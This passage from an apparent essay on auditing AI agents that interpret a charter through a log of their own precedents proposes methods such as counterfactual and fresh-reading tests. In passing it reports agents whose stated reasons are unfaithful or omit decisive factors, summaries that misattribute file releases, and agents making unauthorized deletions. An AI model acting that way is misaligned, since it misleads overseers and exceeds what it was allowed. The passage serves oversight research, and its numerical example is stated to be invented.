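Models also reason unfaithfully on prompts that weren't designed to make them do so. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work in which leading models may answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" It also reports cases where the reasoning contains no false claim but omits an important part of the decision. Some of Tian and colleagues' guards wrote closing summaries that attributed one file's release to another file still under legal hold.

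An agent's stated reason is still some evidence of why it decided as it did, though weaker evidence than its fluency suggests. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that decide whether to intervene in a conversation. Disrupting a model's reasoning often changed its decision, but much of that effect came from breaking the format. Comparing partial reasoning with neutral filler, which isolates the content, showed a modest but reliable effect.

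An auditor can test an agent's stated reason by changing the factor it called decisive and running the case again. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with their own explanations, describes this test. In the port charity's fourth ruling, on machines for the shipyard, the stated reason was "protects livelihoods". An auditor could alter the request so that no jobs are at risk. If the agent still approves, livelihoods were not the real reason. The auditor could then restore the jobs and move the yard sixty miles inland. If the agent now refuses, the location mattered and the stated reason left it out. The auditor would have found that omission before the inland factory applied.

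### Sound at every step

Someone who compares each ruling only with the one before can miss a large change, even when the log's rulings are complete and honest. In the drift model with no weight on the text, each decision moves the reading by 0.01. An auditor who notices any difference of 0.05 or more will never object when comparing consecutive rulings, but will object at the fifth ruling when comparing each one with the charter.

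Lam and colleagues propose an automatic check that rejects any new memory that contradicts a protected set of core facts. If those facts include the port charity's charter, the check should stop the grant to the village dockers, who are plainly not residents. But if they consist of recent rulings, it would stop very little, because no ruling contradicted the one before it.

A log makes the second kind of comparison more likely because its entries tend to cite each other. The port charity's first ruling has to cite the word "poverty" because there are no earlier rulings. If each later ruling cites only the one before it, the fifth is five steps from the charter. The OCC's letters on derivatives developed in much this way. An auditor can automatically count these steps and measure the share of new entries that quote the charter at all. A rising count helps the auditor decide where to look first,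 but it doesn't prove that the reading has changed, since a chain of careful rulings can also be long.

### Testing the log against a fresh reading

A complete log allows a better test, which no human institution could run. The auditor gives the same requests to two copies of the agent, one with the charter and the log and the other with only the charter. The difference between their decisions measures how much the log has changed the agent's interpretation of the charter.

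But models don't always give the same answer twice, so two fresh readings will sometimes disagree. The auditor has to measure this disagreement and subtract it. For a given request, let $p$ be the share of runs with the log in which the agent approves, and $q$ the share of fresh readings in which it approves. A run with the log then disagrees with a fresh reading with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$, and two fresh readings disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$.

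Suppose the port charity's auditor runs six requests 100 times each way, which takes 1,200 calls to the model. The figures are invented.

| Request | Approved with the log | Approved on a fresh reading | Log and fresh reading disagree | Two fresh readings disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food for a destitute family on the quay | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Course for dockers living in the port | 100% | 70% | 30% | 42% |
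| Course for dockers from the village | 100% | 40% | 60% | 48% |
| Retraining at the yard | 90% | 20% | 74% | 32% |
| Machines for the yard | 90% | 10% | 82% | 18% |
| Machines for the inland factory | 80% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Average | 93% | 40% | 54% | 23% |

The log and the fresh reading disagree 54% of the time. The charter's vagueness alone accounts for 23 percentage points of that disagreement, leaving 31 attributable to the log.

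This simple subtraction has a flaw, which shows in the second row. The log raised approval of the resident dockers from 70% to 100%, yet the subtraction gives minus 12. A log makes an agent steadier as well as more generous, and the steadiness cancels some of the change. The auditor can correct for this by also measuring how often two runs with the log disagree, which is $2p(1-p)$, and subtracting the average of the two kinds of ordinary disagreement:

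$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)\big]=(p-q)^2$$

The result is never negative, and it is zero only when the log leaves the approval rate unchanged. Here two runs with the log disagree 11% of the time on average, so the corrected figure is 37 points. That figure doesn't show the direction of the change, so the auditor also needs the approval rates, which the log raised from 40% to 93%.

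The auditor should choose the requests before looking at the results and include some that the charter plainly excludes, because the port charity's reading changed most on those. The test rulings must also stay out of the log, or they will become precedents themselves.

If the organization has kept every version of the log, the auditor can repeat the test with the log as it stood on earlier dates. To find when the agent started approving the inland factory, the auditor can try the first half of the log, then a quarter or three-quarters of it depending on the result, and so on. With 1,000 entries this takes about ten rounds, if the answer changed only once. The auditor can then delete the suspect entry and run the request again to see whether that entry was responsible. Nobody could have run this test on the justices who decided Wickard, because they could not have decided it again without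 remembering the 1937 labour case.

To do all this, the auditor needs the rulings, each request as it arrived, the instructions the agent had, the entries that the search retrieved, and the same version of the model. If the supplier has retired that version, the auditor can't reproduce the old decisions but can still compare the log with a fresh reading by the new model.

### Whose fresh reading?

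The fresh reading is only the model's own interpretation, and the test can't detect a bias that both copies share. If the model interprets "poverty" to include any risk of losing a job, it will approve the dockers with or without the log, and the test will show no difference.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, show that a judgment about compliance can depend heavily on which model makes it. They took 56 principles that Anthropic had written for its Claude models, reworded them as rules, and asked five open-weight models whether the responses in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The figure was more than 85% for a rule about desiring only "humanity's benefit", wording that is close to the mission statements of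 several AI companies.

The researchers also checked which way each model leaned without guidance, using cases in which a narrow and a broad reading of a rule gave opposite answers. All five models leaned towards broad readings overall, though most read a few of the rules narrowly. A broad reading lets an organization do more when the words state a purpose and less when they state a prohibition. The disputed words in the port charity's charter describe a purpose, so a broad leaning would make the fresh reading too generous, and the test would understate how far the readings in the log had moved from a neutral one. The five models tested were mid-sized and are now old, and newer ones may lean differently.

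He and his colleagues tried two ways of reducing disagreement, which they measured with entropy. If $P(y)$ is the share of readers who give answer $y$, the entropy is $-\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$. For a yes-or-no question, this is 0 when all readers agree and 1 when they split evenly. A split of four to one gives 0.72.

First, they left the rules unchanged and told all five models how to interpret them. They tried twelve instructions adapted from legal practice, such as reading a rule narrowly or reading it in light of its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was at or near its highest without these instructions. For some rules, many of the twelve instructions reduced disagreement, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

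Second, they had a model rewrite five vague rules. They then measured disagreement among twelve versions of a single model, each following one of the twelve instructions.

| Original rule | Clarified rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and similar rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
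| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The reductions are large, and most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. A lawyer might disagree, because the first three rules changed from duties to do something into duties to avoid something. A response that describes slavery without comment satisfies the clarified rule but arguably breaks the original. People can more easily agree on whether someone has broken a prohibition, so a search for agreement may favour rules that require less. He et al. accept that their method doesn't guarantee that a clarified rule matches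 what its author intended. An organization that clarifies its charter this way should treat the result as a formal amendment and submit it to whoever has the power to approve one.

For the port charity, an auditor could give the charter to several models that haven't seen the log. If they disagree about the resident dockers, the charter is unclear on that point, and the logged decisions have settled it. If they all refuse the inland factory but the agent with the log approves it, the log has very probably caused an error.

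Asking a model for a fresh reading is a better test for an obscure charity than for the World Bank, because the model was probably trained on accounts of how famous organizations apply their charters. If asked to interpret the Bank's ban on political activity, it may well repeat Shihata's distinction between politics and good governance. Leaving out the log does not remove what the model learned in training, and if a company has trained its model on the log, the reading isn't fresh at all.

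### Finding a change in the cases themselves

An older method detects change in a legal concept without a fresh reader. The computer scientists Edwina Rissland and Timur Friedman presented it in 1995. They described each case by its facts and outcome, and had a program learn a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that sorts the cases by result. The program learned new trees as they added cases in date order, and a change in structure between successive trees suggested that the concept was changing. They tried this on the requirement that debtors propose repayment plans in "good faith" under American personal bankruptcy law.

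The method suits agents because it doesn't rely on the reasons they give. If the port charity's early trees split on whether applicants work in the port, and later trees don't, the condition has stopped affecting decisions, whatever reasons the agent records. The method would also catch changes that no one had thought to cover in the test requests.

The method needs a fair number of cases, including refusals. The port charity's five grants would be useless here, because a tree that always outputs "approve" fits them perfectly. An organization should therefore log the requests its agent turns down. Someone must also decide which facts to record. Without a field for where people work, the program can't detect that work in the port has stopped mattering. And the trees can change because different people have started applying, even if the agent reads the charter the same way. The fresh-reading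 test avoids this problem by using the same requests each time.

### What the remedies cost

The remedy that takes the least work is to require every entry to quote the words of the charter on which it relies. Wang and colleagues tested something similar. They had a small model pick out users' instructions as they arrived and keep them in a separate list, which went back into the prompt after each summary. The list captured over 90% of the instructions, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Picking out the instructions took at most 13 seconds for a history of 100,000 tokens.

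The compliance figures come from multiple-choice questions about clear instructions. In the inbox experiment, repeating the instruction after compaction only reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions from 30 to 13. Yao and colleagues' models followed past decisions even when the prompt included the written policy. An agent could also quote the charter without letting it affect the decision. An auditor could test for this by changing "residents of the port" to "residents of the county" in the charter and checking whether any decision changes.

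Rejudging each unclear case without the log has better support, since it reduced the influence of earlier decisions in experiments by Tian and colleagues and by Yao and colleagues. It takes at least one more call to the model per case and makes decisions somewhat less consistent. Taking a majority of five fresh readings helps only where the charter is fairly clear. In the port charity example, the model approves the yard's machines on 10% of fresh readings, and a majority of five would approve them less than 1% of the time. It approves the village dockers on 40% of readings, and a majority of five would still approve them 32% of the time. A person should decide the cases the charter leaves open, because five more calls cannot settle them.

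Expiry dates have weaker support. Lam and colleagues suggest giving each memory a weight that fades as $e^{-(\Delta\tau/\eta)^{\kappa}}$, where $\Delta\tau$ is the time since the agent last successfully retrieved the memory, and $\eta$ and $\kappa$ set the speed and shape of the decline. A ruling that the agent cites every week would never fade away, however old it was, while a refusal that nobody looks up would disappear. That is nearly the opposite of what a charter needs, so $\Delta\tau$ should be measured from when the agent makes the ruling.

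A fixed schedule may still be a poor way to choose which rulings to review. *ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) tested agents in simulated worlds where facts in their notes went out of date. Agents that never rechecked their notes succeeded on 85.8% of the relevant steps while the notes were true, and on 6.3% once they were false. Fixed schedules failed when the world changed faster or slower than they assumed. Constant rechecking took up 70.7% of all steps. The paper's own method, which rechecked a note only when the answer was worth the effort, used 11.0% of steps and gave better results.

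In their method, the value of a recheck depends on how uncertain the ruling is. Suppose a ruling has a chance $q$ of being wrong, that following a wrong ruling wastes $\ell$, and that suspending a right one forgoes a benefit $g$. A recheck is then worth the smaller of $q\ell$ and $(1-q)g$. With $\ell$ at £10,000 and $g$ at £4,000, a recheck is worth £500 when the chance of error is 5%, £2,800 at 30% and £400 at 90%. A ruling that is almost certainly sound needs no recheck, and one that is almost certainly mistaken should be suspended without one. The same reasoning could help trustees choose which rulings to review, but nobody can check the meaning of "poverty" by looking, as an agent in a simulation can walk to a path and see whether it is closed.

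Expired or overruled entries also have to stop influencing decisions. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested memory systems with pairs of policies, where the revoked policy permitted something the current one prohibited, such as reading full card numbers aloud. By default, one of the systems returned the revoked policy without marking it as revoked. A label may not be enough, since *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that an old memory can still affect an agent's answer even when the agent recognizes that a newer one has replaced it. It is safer to keep expired rulings in an archive that auditors can search but the agent can't. As with an early mistake, the rulings that relied on them also need review.

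Human approval takes more time than any other remedy. If the port charity's agent faces 800 unclear requests a year and a trustee spends 15 minutes on each, approval takes 200 hours. The trustees could save time by letting the agent decide routine requests and reviewing only the rulings it wants to reuse, or only those where a fresh reading of the charter gives a different answer from the log. Until someone approves a ruling, the agent can act on it but can't cite it as precedent.

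None of these experiments tested whether human approval prevents a charter's meaning from drifting. The closest evidence is the success of the strictest filter in Xiong and colleagues' memory experiments, but that filter relied on correct answers, which trustees don't have. Trustees who read an agent's persuasive reason first might also go along with it as regularly as the World Bank's directors went along with the General Counsel, so they should see the request and the charter before the ruling. A chairperson could check whether trustees approve too readily by slipping in twenty plainly wrong rulings and counting how many they reject.
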